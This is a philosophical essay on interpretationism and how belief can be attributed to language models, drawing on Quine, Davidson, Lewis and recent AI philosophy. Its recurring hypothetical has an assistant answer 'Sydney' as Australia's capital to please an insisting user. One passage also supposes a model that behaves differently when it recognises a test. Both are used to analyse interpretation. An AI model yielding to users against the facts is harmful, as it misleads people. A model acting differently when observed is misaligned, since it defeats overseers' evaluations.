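# Who the ideal interpreter of an AI system is

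## Interpreters and attributions of belief

Beliefs, desires and intentions are propositional attitudes, which are mental states directed at a claim about the world. People can have different attitudes toward the same claim, as when one person believes that it will rain and another hopes that it will. People attribute these attitudes to each other, mostly to explain and predict behavior, without examining each other's brains. Interpretationism builds on this practice and holds that a system has a belief or desire if and only if the best interpretation of the system attributes that belief or desire to it. Its best-known defenders are Donald Davidson and Daniel Dennett. Dennett used the term "intentional stance" for predicting a system's behavior by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. The main rival is representationalism, defended by Jerry Fodor and Fred Dretske, which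 holds that a believer also needs an internal state that represents what is believed and plays the right causal role.

Interpretationists disagree about what the interpreter contributes. An ideal interpreter is an imagined interpreter whose evidence, reasoning and method are good enough for their verdict to count as correct. On the judgement-dependent version, which the philosopher Alex Byrne calls "interpretivism", it is knowable a priori that the facts about belief match what an ideal interpreter would judge. On the best-theory version, the physical facts and the constraints on interpretation together determine what the subject believes, and talk of an interpreter is only a way of picturing this. One such constraint is charity, the rule that an interpreter should interpret the subject as largely rational and largely right.

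Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, set out a version of the best-theory view that gives "best" a fairly definite meaning. They hold that a system has attitudes if and only if the hypothesis that it has them explains its behaviour well. They judge explanations by accuracy, by power (the hypothesis yields predictions across many circumstances that one can specify independently) and by tractability (the predictions are easy to derive). The hypothesis that an apple falls because it wants to reach the ground is tractable, but nobody can specify independently when an apple will want this, so the hypothesis has almost no power and gravity is a better explanation. Attitudes do provide the better explanation when a person buys coffee. Atomic physics might predict the purchase more accurately, but no one could do the calculation. Attributing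 to the person a desire for coffee and a belief about where to get it easily predicts the purchase, and also predicts that the person will not want more after drinking a lot of it.

Interpreters can be wrong even when they are sincere. An ancient animist may have believed that apples want to fall. Lederman and Mahowald also imagine a person who talks for an hour with ELIZA, a scripted chatbot from the 1960s, and becomes sure that it has beliefs. But the hypothesis that ELIZA is a lookup table is more accurate and more powerful, since it predicts the chatbot's mistakes, so ELIZA has no beliefs. Interpretationists therefore need to explain what puts one interpreter in a better position than another.

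### How interpreters differ

Interpreters can differ in the evidence they have. The person fooled by ELIZA, for example, talked with it for an hour but did not see the program. For AI systems, the standard division is between output-only access, which lets an interpreter prompt a model and read its replies, and internal access, which also lets the interpreter read and alter the model's inner workings. It also matters how much evidence the interpreter has, and whether they may use only the system's actual behaviour or also what it would have done in other circumstances.

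Two interpreters with the same evidence may still use different methods. If a friend says something absurd, a very charitable interpreter will look for a joke or a slip of the tongue, while a less charitable one will attribute a false belief to the friend. Lederman and Mahowald's criteria allow the same kind of disagreement, because they require a good enough combination of accuracy, power and tractability without specifying how to weigh one against another.

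An interpreter's prior knowledge also matters. Most interpreters share a language with their subject and already know a good deal about how such subjects behave. In the extreme case, which philosophers call "radical interpretation", the interpreter works out the subject's beliefs, desires and meanings with no prior knowledge of any of them. But prior theory can also mislead. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, trace much of the polarised debate about AI to unstated assumptions about meaning and mind, which determine what researchers count as relevant evidence. They give the example of someone who knows that developers trained a system to predict the next word and infers that predicting words is all it does. They call this the redescription fallacy, which confuses the objective that shaped a system with a full description of what the system can do.

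Interpreters also have different purposes. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein give three reasons for caring whether AI systems have beliefs and desires: people will increasingly deal with these systems and want to understand them, others may be able to harm a being that has desires, and worries about AI safety tend to presuppose that the systems have goals. A rough attribution is enough for someone who only wants to predict the next reply, but someone deciding whether a system has interests needs to know that its desires are coherent.

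An attribution of belief is interest-relative if its truth depends on the purpose for which someone makes it. It is interpreter-relative if it is true or false only relative to a given interpreter, with no further fact about who is right. Both differ from indeterminacy, in which two interpretations fit all the relevant facts equally well and nothing settles which is right. All three differ from the ordinary situation in which one interpreter has seen less than another.

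### Language models as subjects of interpretation

A language model is a neural network, a large web of simple computing units joined by connections whose strengths are numbers called weights. Training adjusts these weights gradually. In pretraining, the network processes a body of text, often trillions of words long, and an algorithm changes the weights so that the network gives a higher probability to whatever token (a word or part of a word) comes next. After "To be or not to", most of the probability should fall on "be". As Millière and Buckner explain, the pretrained network continues text plausibly but does not reliably follow instructions. In post-training, developers turn it into an assistant by training it further on sample conversations and then on human rankings of its replies, to favour helpful, honest and harmless ones.

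A model's weights don't change when a user types a prompt. The text passes through the network as long lists of numbers, called activations, which are specific to that text. The network then outputs a probability for each possible next token. Software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the network again until the reply is complete. Because the choice is usually partly random, one prompt can lead to several different replies. Goldstein and Levinstein relate weights and activations to an older distinction, on which a model's weights would store its dispositional (standing) representations and its activations would be its occurrent representations, the ones in use at the moment.

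Lederman and Mahowald think an interpretationist already has a case for attributing beliefs to a language model. Suppose someone tells a model that Lu is a professor of French history and asks for a list of Lu's features. The model may reply that Lu does research, teaches students, holds office hours and reads French. An interpreter could correctly explain this reply in terms of the training data, the prediction objective and the weights, but that explanation is of little practical use for predicting the model's next answer. The interpreter can predict much of the list at once by supposing that the model believes Lu is a professor of French history and has ordinary beliefs about such professors. For older programs that chose each word by looking at the few words before it, the mechanical explanation was easy to use, and attributing beliefs added little.

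Lederman and Mahowald's other argument concerns names. They had GPT-4 choose a real historical figure and describe that person under an invented name. The model described "Marion Starlight", a pamphleteer of the French Revolution who was involved in the Committee of Public Safety and whose career ended in the Thermidorian Reaction. The name seems to refer to Robespierre, though nobody had used it for him before. On a standard theory, a new name gets its reference from an intention of whoever introduces it, so either the model has intentions, the theory needs revising, or the name does not refer. Lederman and Mahowald have some sympathy with the last option, and they count the example as only some evidence that the model has attitudes. They also stress that their claim is modest, since on many views spiders and fish have beliefs, and an interpretationist can attribute beliefs to a language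 model without supposing that it is conscious.

Goldstein and Levinstein are more hesitant. They cite coding agents as a case in favour of attributing attitudes. These are programs built on language models that split a goal into steps, write and test code, and try again when a plan fails. It is natural to describe such a program as having beliefs about the code and an intention to follow its plan. But its goals come from the user's instructions, and an agent that starts each session with no memory of earlier ones has no lasting set of beliefs (this is less of a problem for systems whose memory carries over). Goldstein and Levinstein regard instability as potentially the most serious threat to attributing attitudes. Slightly rewording a question can change a model's behaviour considerably, which makes it hard to see its replies as means to a single end.

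Goldstein and Levinstein offer two ways to explain a model's inconsistency across sessions. Perhaps each session produces a separate agent with its own beliefs and desires, so the agent playing chess today has no interest in yesterday's poetry. Or perhaps one stable goal, such as pleasing the user, lies behind all the sessions, and what the model says differs from what it believes. They endorse neither explanation and leave the question open. Lederman and Mahowald say an interpretationist can tolerate local inconsistency in a model, as in people, but a model that contradicted itself about everything would have no beliefs at all. Others hold firmer views, which in Millière and Buckner's survey range from critics who think attributing any belief to a language model is a category error to Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever, who argue that a system that answers questions must have the beliefs and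 intentions that answering involves.

### Weights, instance or persona

To treat each session as a separate agent is to change the subject of the attribution. "The model" in everyday talk covers several candidates, which Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, set out in some detail:

- The model proper is the function that an architecture and a set of weights define. It is the same in every conversation and does not change during any of them.
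- A physical instance is a piece of hardware running the model over some period. A single conversation may move between servers in different states, and one chip may serve many conversations at once.
- A virtual instance is the model as it runs in one conversation, on whatever hardware.
- A thread is a series of virtual instances that take over a conversation from one another, so that it survives even when the provider switches to a different model halfway.
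- A persona is a stable, recognisable profile of dispositions that people can interpret as a character with broadly coherent beliefs, values and traits. Post-training makes the helpful assistant the usual one.

An interpretationist chooses whichever of these entities is easiest to predict by attributing attitudes to it. Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman took this approach in 2025. According to Beckmann and Butlin, they look for an entity whose behaviour can be predicted from a coherent and fairly simple set of beliefs and desires, without dividing the system into needlessly small pieces. The model itself fails this test because its behaviour varies too much between conversations. Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, settles on something tied to a conversation thread and calls it a "quasi-agent" with quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires.

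Beckmann and Butlin prefer the virtual instance to the thread, for a reason that only someone with access to the model's internals would find. They cite an experiment in which Claude, Anthropic's model, had to write a line rhyming with "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". A pattern of activation for "rabbit" appeared before the line began and steered the words towards it. If a second model took over after "His hunger", it would receive the text so far but not those activations, and might well steer the line towards "habit" instead. The switch might not show in the transcript, so a reader could go on attributing a single set of intentions to one continuous partner, while an engineer would see one set of internal states replaced by another.

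Personas complicate this further. Users can push an assistant out of its usual character within one conversation, so even a virtual instance may lack a coherent set of attitudes. Beckmann and Butlin seriously consider the idea that an instance or a model is the believer only to the extent that it keeps to one persona. They report a finding by Lampinen and colleagues that a direction in a model's activations which marks claims as true or false shifts with the persona the model has adopted. An interpreter who read the model's internals would then still have to choose between candidate believers, since the internals may reflect only the adopted persona's attitudes.

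### The Canberra example

In a hypothetical case, an assistant built on a language model answers "Canberra" when a user simply asks for the capital of Australia. When a user has insisted over several messages that the capital is Sydney, it answers the same question with "Sydney". The model's weights are the same in both conversations.

A user who insisted that Sydney is the capital of Australia, and who has seen only the reply in which the assistant agreed, would naturally conclude that the assistant believes it, as they would of a person who said so. A user who had simply asked what the capital is would have equal reason to conclude that the assistant believes it is Canberra.

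A tester with a thousand replies, half to plain questions and half after insistence on Sydney, can see what neither user could, that the assistant says Canberra when asked plainly and Sydney when pressed. This rules out a fixed belief in Sydney but leaves several hypotheses. The assistant may believe throughout that the capital is Canberra and want to please the user. It may want to inform the user, and change its belief when the user insists. Or it may have no belief about the capital, only a habit of producing whichever city the conversation favours. Replies to this one question cannot separate the hypotheses, because belief and desire produce behaviour jointly, and an interpreter who changes one can usually adjust the other to fit. After insisting on Sydney, the tester could also ask where Australia's parliament sits, or which city a new ambassador should move to. Answers that still point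 to Canberra would support the first hypothesis. A consistent shift to Sydney would suggest a change of belief, though an assistant determined to please the user might answer the same way. Answers scattered at random would suggest that it has no belief about the capital.

The tester's verdict also depends on what the tester takes the subject to be. If each virtual instance is a separate subject, some may believe that Australia's capital is Sydney and others that it is Canberra, which is no more inconsistent than two strangers disagreeing. If the subject is the model itself, it looks inconsistent. If the subject is a persona, it could be a character that knows the capital but gives in under pressure.

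An engineer with access to the weights can look at the activations while the assistant is producing "Sydney", search for a state that normally accompanies "Canberra", and alter it to see whether the replies change. Many engineers who found such a state would say that the assistant believes one thing and says another. Representationalists would welcome the evidence, and Goldstein and Levinstein expect internal access to make the question easier for representationalists to answer. Lederman and Mahowald's interpretationist does not require any particular internal state for belief, and would ask whether the discovery helps explain the assistant's behaviour better.

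Suppose that a traveller acts on the answer "Sydney", loses money and sues the company. A court would have the one conversation and any test records the parties produce, and it would want to know who is liable for the false statement. It might find from the tester's records that the assistant "knew" the right answer, or it might equally decline to attribute knowledge to software and ask what the company knew. Either finding would settle liability between the two parties, which was not the aim of the tester or the engineer.

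The last interpreter is the model itself. People presume that a speaker is right about what they themselves believe and mean, which is called first-person authority. The insisting user could ask the assistant what it really believes, but the answer would be another sampled reply, produced under the same pressure as the last. The assistant might say "Sydney", or it might admit that the capital is Canberra and that it had been giving in to the user. The instance that replies also cannot see the other conversation unless someone pastes it in, so it cannot compare its answers in the two conversations, as the tester can.

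## Interpreters who see only behaviour

The tester in the Canberra example had only the assistant's replies to work from. Philosophers first examined that position by imagining a field linguist among people whose language no outsider has learned. Quine (1960), in *Word and Object*, calls the linguist's task radical translation. Without a dictionary, a related language or a translator, the linguist can use only what he sees happening around the speakers and what they say and do in response.

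### Quine's linguist

A rabbit runs past, a speaker says "Gavagai", and the linguist writes down "Rabbit" as a first guess. To test it, he has to ask "Gavagai?" in different situations and note whether the speaker assents, dissents or does neither, though asking risks putting words into the speaker's mouth. Listening isn't enough, because speakers volunteer only one sentence at a time. If the language has separate one-word sentences for "Animal", "White" and "Rabbit", a linguist who only listens never hears that someone who said "Rabbit" would also have agreed to "Animal".

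The interpreter first has to work out which response means assent. If the two usual responses are "Evet" and "Yok", he can repeat people's own remarks back to them and see which response he mostly gets. He can also answer their remarks with each word and see which one leaves them calmer. If his later work goes badly, he guesses again.

Quine calls what the linguist is measuring the stimulus meaning of a sentence for one speaker at one time. It has an affirmative and a negative part. The affirmative stimulus meaning is the class of stimulations that would trigger assent to the sentence. A stimulation triggers assent if the speaker would dissent when asked the sentence after some other stimulation, then assent when asked again after this one. The negative stimulus meaning is defined the same way, with assent and dissent swapped. The linguist translates "Gavagai" as "Rabbit" because the stimulus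 meaning of "Gavagai" for the speaker roughly matches that of "Rabbit" for the linguist.

The match is never exact. A speaker may assent after a poor glimpse because he saw rabbits there earlier, because he recognises a local fly that is found near rabbits, or because a bystander points and says "Gavagai". He may dissent with the rabbit's ears in plain view because he thinks the linguist wants something to shoot. The linguist can filter out one person's private information by questioning different speakers. This doesn't filter out what everybody knows, such as the habits of the fly, and Quine sees no principled way to separate that shared knowledge from the meaning of the word.

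A tester can easily sample something like stimulus meaning from a language model, using text in place of light on the eye. The tester puts a sentence to the model after various texts and records whether it agrees. But on Quine's definition, a user's insistence that Sydney is the capital counts as a stimulation that prompts assent to "Sydney is the capital of Australia", just as the bystander's word does. The tester can remove whatever is peculiar to one conversation by varying the users and the wording, as the linguist varies informants. A tendency to agree with every user would remain, as the fly's influence does.

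Even a perfect match between the sentences would leave open what the word "gavagai" refers to. It might apply to rabbits, to brief temporal stages of rabbits, or to undetached rabbit parts. It might also name the whole scattered mass of rabbit in the world, or rabbithood. Pointing does not help, since anyone who points at a rabbit also points at a stage and a part of one. The linguist could ask whether this gavagai is the same as that one, but first he needs to translate "the same". If he takes some local expression to mean "is the same as", he will conclude that gavagais are rabbits. He could instead take it to mean "is a stage of the same animal as" and conclude from the same answers that gavagais are rabbit stages.

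Quine calls such assumptions analytical hypotheses, and a full set of them gives the linguist a translation manual. He argues that rival manuals can fit everything speakers are disposed to say and still give incompatible translations of countless sentences. He thinks no fact would then make either manual right or wrong. He admits that he cannot produce two such manuals for a real language, because the second would require redoing the whole translation. Linguists expect short words to stand for whole, conspicuous objects, which favours "rabbit" over "rabbit part". Quine accepts this as good practice but denies that it is a law about how people speak.

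More evidence would not single out one translation manual, because Quine's thesis is that rival manuals can fit every disposition the speakers have. A tester who could run a model on every possible prompt would still have rival manuals to choose from.

### Davidson's radical interpreter

Davidson adapted Quine's set-up in his 1973 paper "Radical Interpretation". His interpreter wants to know what the speaker believes as well as what the speaker's words mean. The evidence is a list of sentences that the speaker holds true, with the circumstances in which they do so. One entry might record that the speaker holds "Es regnet" true when it is raining nearby.

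The interpreter's theory of meaning consists of T-sentences, which state the conditions under which a sentence is true. Williams's *Davidson on reference* gives simple English examples, such as: "Asa runs" is true if and only if Asa runs. Adding "not" and "and" produces "Not: Asa runs", "Asa runs and Not: Asa runs", and endlessly many more sentences, each of which needs its own T-sentence. A usable theory therefore derives them all from a finite set of rules. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson* explains that speakers are finite yet understand indefinitely many sentences. The examples look trivial because English appears on both sides. For K, the interpreter would write that "Es regnet", spoken by K at some time, is true if and only if it is raining near K at that time.

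K holds the sentence true partly because of what it means and partly because of what K believes. An interpreter who knew either could work out the other, but the radical interpreter starts with neither. The interpreter therefore begins with charity, provisionally assuming that K believes what is obvious in the circumstances, for instance that it is raining when rain is falling on K, and works out the meanings from there. Once enough sentences fit those meanings, the interpreter can revise the assumption and decide that K is sometimes wrong.

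In *The Interpersonal Comparison of Values*, Davidson describes two pressures on this process, one to make the speaker's beliefs true and one to make them consistent, both by the interpreter's own standards. Quine had already applied the second to logic, arguing that a translator who reports that the natives accept "p and not p" has probably mistranslated them. Davidson thinks an interpreter has to begin this way, and does not do so out of generosity, because an interpreter can make sense of a disagreement only against a background of agreement. A person can believe a sentence such as "it is raining" or want it to be true, so each decision about what a sentence means affects what the interpreter can say about both beliefs and desires.

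Davidson's interpreter starts with evidence about which sentences a speaker holds true, but to hold a sentence true is already to have a belief about it. Byrne, in *Interpretivism*, asks why an interpreter may start from these attitudes when she may not start from beliefs or meanings, though he grants the assumption for the sake of argument. It is harder to grant for a language model, which can write "Sydney is the capital of Australia" in a short story, in a list of common mistakes, or because a user kept insisting on it. In the last case, the tester is trying to find out whether the model holds the sentence true, so the transcripts are not yet the kind of evidence Davidson's method requires.

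### Homely and radical interpreters

Byrne criticises the judgement-dependent version of interpretationism. He finds it in both Dennett and Davidson, but thinks they have different ideal interpreters in mind.

Dennett's interpreter, as Byrne reads him, does what people ordinarily do when they decide what someone believes, except that she never misapplies the unwritten rules, loses concentration or gets the non-mental facts wrong. She may use anything that ordinary people treat as evidence, including blinks and reddening ears, and hidden cameras can collect it for her. She can't start out knowing what the subject believes, since that would make the theory trivial. She also has to see the subject. Byrne compares her to someone judging a painting, who couldn't do it from a written description of the colour patches alone.

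Davidson's radical interpreter uses a method that nobody uses in everyday life. Her evidence is a bare description of what the subject did and when, and Byrne sees no reason why she couldn't receive it in a laboratory without ever meeting the subject. Quine's linguist is different. Byrne notes that Quine's argument would be unaffected if God did the translating, because it concerns what the facts leave open, not what a person could discover. David Lewis's interpreter, who knows all the physical facts, is like Quine's linguist in this respect.

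With a text-only chatbot, both interpreters would receive the same transcript. The homely interpreter would lose the face, the voice and the blinks, but she would still read replies as remarks that somebody means, the habit that misled the person who talked to ELIZA. (An idealised interpreter would know about the script, if ordinary people count that as evidence.) The radical interpreter already worked from records, but half of her usual record would be missing. She could see which sentences the model produced and which text came before them, but not the circumstances in the world, such as the weather.

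One of Byrne's objections applies only to the homely interpreter, because it depends on her being present. He imagines a believer with extraordinary senses who believes, on excellent evidence, that nobody is observing him. Any homely interpreter who came to observe him would change his mind, so she could never discover that belief. A model that recognised tests and behaved differently in them would pose a similar problem. An interpreter of chatbots has an advantage here, since she can read the log of an ordinary conversation after it has ended.

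### The unreported rabbit

Byrne's second objection, the problem of actuality, applies to both interpreters. Someone walking alone in a forest glimpses a motionless rabbit in tall grass and thinks "a rabbit", but gives no sign of it and forgets the rabbit before the walk is over. An interpreter who knows everything the walker did will find no evidence that the walker believed there was a rabbit ahead. She might even hear the walker say later, sincerely, that there were no rabbits. Yet the walker did believe it. If a rabbit hunter had come along a moment afterwards, a helpful walker would have reported the sighting.

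So the interpreter has to know what the subject would have done in other circumstances. Byrne considers giving her a long list of such facts, but objects that nobody has said which circumstances belong on it. The list also could not include what the subject would have believed, because the interpreter is supposed to discover facts of that kind. And neither an ordinary observer nor an anthropologist has such a list, so an interpreter who had one would no longer be an idealised version of either. Byrne could find no clear argument for the judgement-dependent view in Dennett or Davidson. He reasons that any argument they offer must start from the ordinary observer or the anthropologist, and therefore fails.

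On a more cautious view, the interpreter may miss some beliefs, but the ones she does attribute are real. Byrne replies with the example of a person who looks at a cup, says there is a cup on the table and reaches for it when the tea is ready. The person may secretly think the cup is a clever illusion. To rule this out, the interpreter again needs to know what the person would have done in other circumstances.

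An interpreter of a language model has much of what Byrne's interpreter lacks. Suppose a user tells an assistant that she is flying to Sydney to tour the federal parliament, and asks what to pack. The assistant lists clothes and doesn't mention that the parliament is in Canberra. If the assistant were a person, the chance to find out whether they had noticed the mistake would soon pass. But a tester with the same weights and the full text can restart the conversation from that exact point and add "Does anything in my plan look wrong?", or ask for an itinerary in another copy. The model's choice of words is partly random, so the tester can repeat each version many times and count the results. The tester can run as many of these tests as the budget allows without disturbing the original conversation. The answers come from a copy, but Byrne accepts that an exact duplicate of the subject in duplicate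 surroundings would serve the homely interpreter equally well.

Questioning the assistant in a rerun gives weaker evidence than the hunter gets from questioning the walker. The walker may be well past the grass by the time the hunter asks, and can then answer correctly only from having seen the rabbit. The assistant still has the user's sentence in its text, so the question may cause it to work out the mistake for the first time. A correct answer shows that it could detect the mistake when asked, but not that it had already done so. An itinerary that goes to Canberra without comment would be somewhat better evidence, because the request does not hint at a mistake. Reruns are also less exact for an assistant that searches the live web or sends messages, since the tester can restore the text but not the state of the world.

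None of this defends the view Byrne attacks against his objection, because somebody still has to say which prompts count, and a tester with ten thousand reruns is not doing what people do when they wonder what a friend believes. The best-theory version gains more, because it requires the model's dispositions to determine its beliefs but doesn't require the person who studies them to resemble an ordinary human observer. Byrne says explicitly that he does not dispute here the claim that mental facts depend on behavioural dispositions. How well real testers predict models from such samples is a separate, experimental question.

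### A language already in common

The homely interpreter also has to understand what the subject says, which Byrne calls the problem of language. If we assume she knows the language from the outset, we already give her knowledge of much of what the subject believes. But an idealised English speaker set down in China might not learn Chinese by everyday interpretive methods.

The radical interpreter is supposed to learn a language from scratch. Byrne finds only one argument that the interpreter must succeed, a short one in Davidson's later work. Davidson argues that because language is social, its meanings must be publicly available, and that observable behaviour therefore determines them. Byrne accepts hardly any of this. People learn a great deal about the world from evidence that doesn't determine what they learn. In conversation, they arguably observe people stating and asking things, rather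 than bare sound and movement. And even if others can learn a language by watching some of its speakers, they may not be able to learn it from the speaker they want to interpret, who may say little.

A chatbot replies in the interpreter's own language, but the interpreter still relies on what Quine calls homophonic translation, the practice of taking another person's words to mean what one's own mean. People do this automatically and stop when the result is too absurd. When someone answers a question with "yes and no", for instance, the listener assumes that the question has two senses. The practice has a good basis between people, because they learned their words in similar ways, surrounded by the things the words are about. A model trained on text learned its words very differently.

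### Why Davidson thought text was not enough

Davidson (1990) asks in *Turing's test* whether an interpreter could bridge that gap by conversation alone. In Alan Turing's test, an interrogator exchanges typed messages with two hidden respondents and has to say which is the person and which is the computer. Davidson drops the competition, which rewards tricks, and has the interrogator judge whether a single object thinks.

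If the object answers in good English and appears to know about the world, Davidson agrees that this can't be an accident and that thought must be responsible for the answers. But the thought may not be the object's. A programmer who understands English could have supplied connections between words, and the object could be shuffling the words according to those connections. The answers would then have a meaning, but the object would not mean anything by them. The interrogator cannot tell whether the object means anything, because nothing on the screen shows how its words connect with things in the world.

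Davidson argues that Turing's test leaves out too much outward evidence, though he doesn't object to relying on such evidence. When we meet a person, we either assume they learned the language in the usual way or watch what they respond to, but Turing's interrogator can do neither. Davidson would therefore bring the object being tested into the open, where the interrogator can see it respond to things they can both observe. He calls this a three-way interaction among object, interrogator and a shared world.

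Davidson's triangulation argument makes a stronger claim. Any belief has many causes, and *The Relevance of Radical Interpretation*, a paper on his account of belief, presents the problem as identifying which of them the belief is about. When a child says "table", the causes include the table, the light and the child's own nerves. Davidson answers that the relevant cause is the one both the child and the interpreter respond to, which is the table. In a 1992 paper he concludes that without a second creature responding to the first, there is no answer to what the first creature's concepts are about. Byrne finds this extraordinary because it seems to imply that if nobody ever overhears him saying "chair", nothing settles what he refers to by it. Davidson can't reply that an interpreter would have understood Byrne if one had been present, because that would concede that the second creature was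 never needed.

Byrne's criticism does not refute the weaker claim, that an interrogator with only the text cannot find out what the object means. That claim is also more useful here because it concerns what an interpreter can know.

### Pictures, tools and a shared scene

A defender of text-only models could reply that their words have a history that leads back to the world, since people who had seen dogs wrote about dogs and the model learned from what they wrote. Davidson anticipates a similar reply. He says that knowledge of dogs will have played some role in any computer's past, but that this may not be enough for the computer to know anything about dogs. He borrows an example from Hilary Putnam of a speaker who learned the word "dog" entirely from other creatures that look just like dogs. The speaker says "That's a dog" at all the right moments but doesn't mean what we mean. But Davidson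 also counts correspondence among the ways of coming to know a person, so he can't think that contact through writing is worthless. He thinks some such contact must rest on plenty of direct experience, though he admits that he can't say exactly how much.

Systems that take images change the interpreter's position more directly. DeVita points out in *How Should We Interpret Large Language Models?* that modern models learn from images as well as text. A tester can now ask Quine's question in nearly its original form, with photographs of a rabbit, then a hare, then an empty field. The tester can also show the model an unlabelled map of Australia and ask it to mark Canberra. Tester and model respond to the same picture, and the tester can change it and see whether the model's answer changes accordingly.

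The tester again has to choose between possible causes if a sceptic says that the model's words are about the pictures and not the animals. As Davidson suggests, the tester can look for the cause that the responses have in common. If the model gives matching answers to two photographs of one dog, a drawing of it and a written description, the dog is what those inputs share.

Tools give the interpreter another kind of shared scene. When a coding agent reports that a test fails, the programmer can see the failure too. The programmer can then fix the code without telling the agent and check whether its next report changes. Both can observe the test results, and the agent acts on them as well as describing them. This comes close to the interaction Davidson asked for with words like "file" and "error", but it gives little help in interpreting a word like "dog".

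Davidson would still want to know how the system came by its dispositions. He denies that a computer means anything merely because its program and sensors make it answer "That's a dog" when a dog is in range. Training on millions of captioned photographs looks more like learning than like installing a finished program, though he does not address whether photographs can replace contact with actual dogs. In *Representation and Interpretation*, an essay in his collection *Problems of Rationality*, he also says that a computer which gives the departure time of a flight from Turin doesn't know the time, because it has no idea what a flight is or where Turin is. That doubt is less convincing now that a model can answer questions about both at length.

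DeVita's own worry would remain even if the interpreter could see everything the system did. He grants that interpreting models in terms of belief and desire gives a coherent account of their behaviour. But he objects that the words "belief" and "desire" imply psychological states like those of living things, as when someone says that a robot vacuum cleaner wants to clean the floor. He would rather describe, in neutral terms, the relations between a query, a store of information and an output. An interpretationist denies that the words imply such states, and can deny that the vacuum cleaner has beliefs and desires for the same reason that ELIZA doesn't.

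### Two interpretations of "Sydney"

A radical interpreter might explain the answer "Sydney" in the Canberra example in two ways, which differ over both meaning and belief.

On the first interpretation, the assistant uses "capital" in the usual sense, so "Sydney is the capital of Australia" is true if and only if Sydney is the official capital. The user has persuaded the assistant that it is, and this belief is false. On the second, the assistant has adopted what it takes to be the user's usage, in which a country's capital is its best-known city. The sentence is then true if and only if Sydney is Australia's best-known city, which the assistant reasonably believes. Charity gives some support to each interpretation. The second avoids attributing a blunder to the assistant, but it requires a common word to change meaning halfway through a conversation.

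The tester can rerun the conversation from just after "Sydney" and ask one further question in each copy.

| Further prompt | If the assistant has a false belief | If the word has changed its meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Where does Australia's parliament sit? | Sydney | Canberra |
| What is the capital of Turkey? | Ankara | Istanbul |
| What do you mean by "capital"? | The official seat of government | The best-known city |

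If the assistant were only trying to please the user, it would probably answer Canberra and Ankara, since this user has never mentioned the parliament or Turkey. Neither column of the table contains that pair.

Someone who insists that the assistant holds the false belief could still explain why it puts the parliament in Canberra. Perhaps it thinks that Australia's parliament sits outside the capital, as the Dutch parliament does. The tester can ask about that too. Each such explanation attributes another odd belief to the assistant, and at some point the other interpretation is plainly better, although no single reply has refuted this one. No prompt could decide between Quine's rival interpretations. An interpreter could take "Canberra" to refer to a city or to the present stage of a city and adjust the rest of the translation to fit, and a traveller who relied on the answer would end up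 in the same place either way.

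## Lewis's interpreter who knows all physical facts

David Lewis gave his interpreter every physical fact, whereas Quine and Davidson gave theirs only what an observer could see and hear. In *Radical Interpretation*, Lewis (1974) imagines an interpreter who starts out knowing everything about a man called Karl as a physical system, but nothing about what he believes, wants or means. Lewis calls the physical facts P, and the problem is to work out the rest from P.

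### What the interpreter knows and what she solves for

P records how Karl moves, what forces he exerts, and what light, sound and chemicals he takes in or gives off. It does the same for every part of him, down to the mass and charge of each particle, and it covers his past as well as his present. If Karl turned out to have an astral body, P would include its physics. P also includes causal facts and counterfactual facts (what would have happened if something had been different). So the walker who glimpsed a rabbit and told nobody is not a problem here, because P includes what sounds the walker would have made if a hunter had come along and asked.

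The interpreter solves for Karl's beliefs and desires as expressed in our language (which Lewis labels Ao), the same beliefs and desires as expressed in Karl's language (Ak), and the meanings of Karl's sentences (M). Suppose Karl speaks pig Latin. The interpreter may discover that he believes snow is white, and also that he holds the belief expressed by "Ownsnay isyay itewhay". Until she knows what that sentence means, she can't tell that the two beliefs are the same. Beliefs and desires come in degrees and change over time, so a complete solution would be a very long list, with a degree and a time for each entry.

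### The six constraints

P describes the physical facts without mentioning beliefs, so the interpreter needs principles that connect those facts to the mental ones. Lewis takes these principles from the common sense people use to understand each other. He excludes scientific discoveries because belief and desire are concepts everyone shares, and a theory that went beyond common sense would no longer be about them. He lists six principles, but says some may be redundant and others may be missing.

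- Charity: Karl believes and desires what he ought to, by our standards. This allows for his having led a different life. Some single way of learning from evidence should lead to roughly our beliefs from our experience and roughly Karl's beliefs from his. Similarly, some shared set of basic values should lie behind both his desires and ours.
- Rationalisation: Karl's beliefs and desires give him good reasons for what he does. Of the things he could do at a given moment, he does the one with the highest expected utility, which is the average value of its possible outcomes weighted by how likely he thinks they are.
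- Truthfulness: Karl tries to say only what is true in his language, believes what others tell him in it, and expects them to do the same.
- Generativity: a finite and fairly simple set of rules gives the meanings of all Karl's sentences.
- Manifestation: unless Karl has a reason to deceive or keep a secret, the sentences he could be brought to utter are mostly ones he believes.
- Triangle: if a sentence of Karl's means the same as one of ours, he believes or desires what it says to the same degree, whichever language we use to report it.

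Suppose Karl looks at a black sky and picks up an umbrella. Perhaps he is 90 per cent sure of rain, would mind getting wet (a loss of 10, say) and would slightly mind carrying the umbrella (a loss of 2). Leaving it behind has an expected loss of 9, so he does better to take it. Or perhaps he is only 5 per cent sure of rain but dreads getting wet (a loss of 100). Leaving the umbrella then has an expected loss of 5, so he still does better to take it. Or perhaps he is certain of sunshine and loves carrying umbrellas. Rationalisation permits all three interpretations. Charity counts against the last two, because light from the black sky reached Karl's eyes and anyone with our way of learning would have expected rain.

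Karl then calls "Ainray!" to a neighbour, who goes back for her own umbrella. Truthfulness favours a meaning on which Karl wants to call this out only when rain is coming, and expects his neighbour to know that. Generativity counts against a language in which the word means rain on weekdays and snow at weekends, even if Karl has only ever used it on weekdays. Once the interpreter settles on "rain is coming", the Triangle principle implies that Karl is 90 per cent sure of the claim "Ainray" expresses. Manifestation then provides a check, since Karl should normally be willing to say the word.

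In the 1974 paper, Karl's beliefs and desires have to make sense only of what he actually does. Elliott explains in *Radical Misinterpretation* that Lewis later required them to make sense of what Karl would have done given other evidence, too. In a simplified model, a function C gives how probable Karl takes each way the world might be, and a function U gives how much he values each. If Karl received some evidence e, his probabilities would become C(·|e), his old probabilities revised on the assumption that e is true. He should then do whatever has the highest expected utility according to C(·|e) and U. This has to hold for every e that Karl might have received. For example, a man who loved carrying umbrellas would take one even on a clear day. If P implies that Karl would have left his umbrella at home on a clear day, the interpretation that he loves carrying umbrellas fails, even if the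 sky has never been clear in his lifetime.

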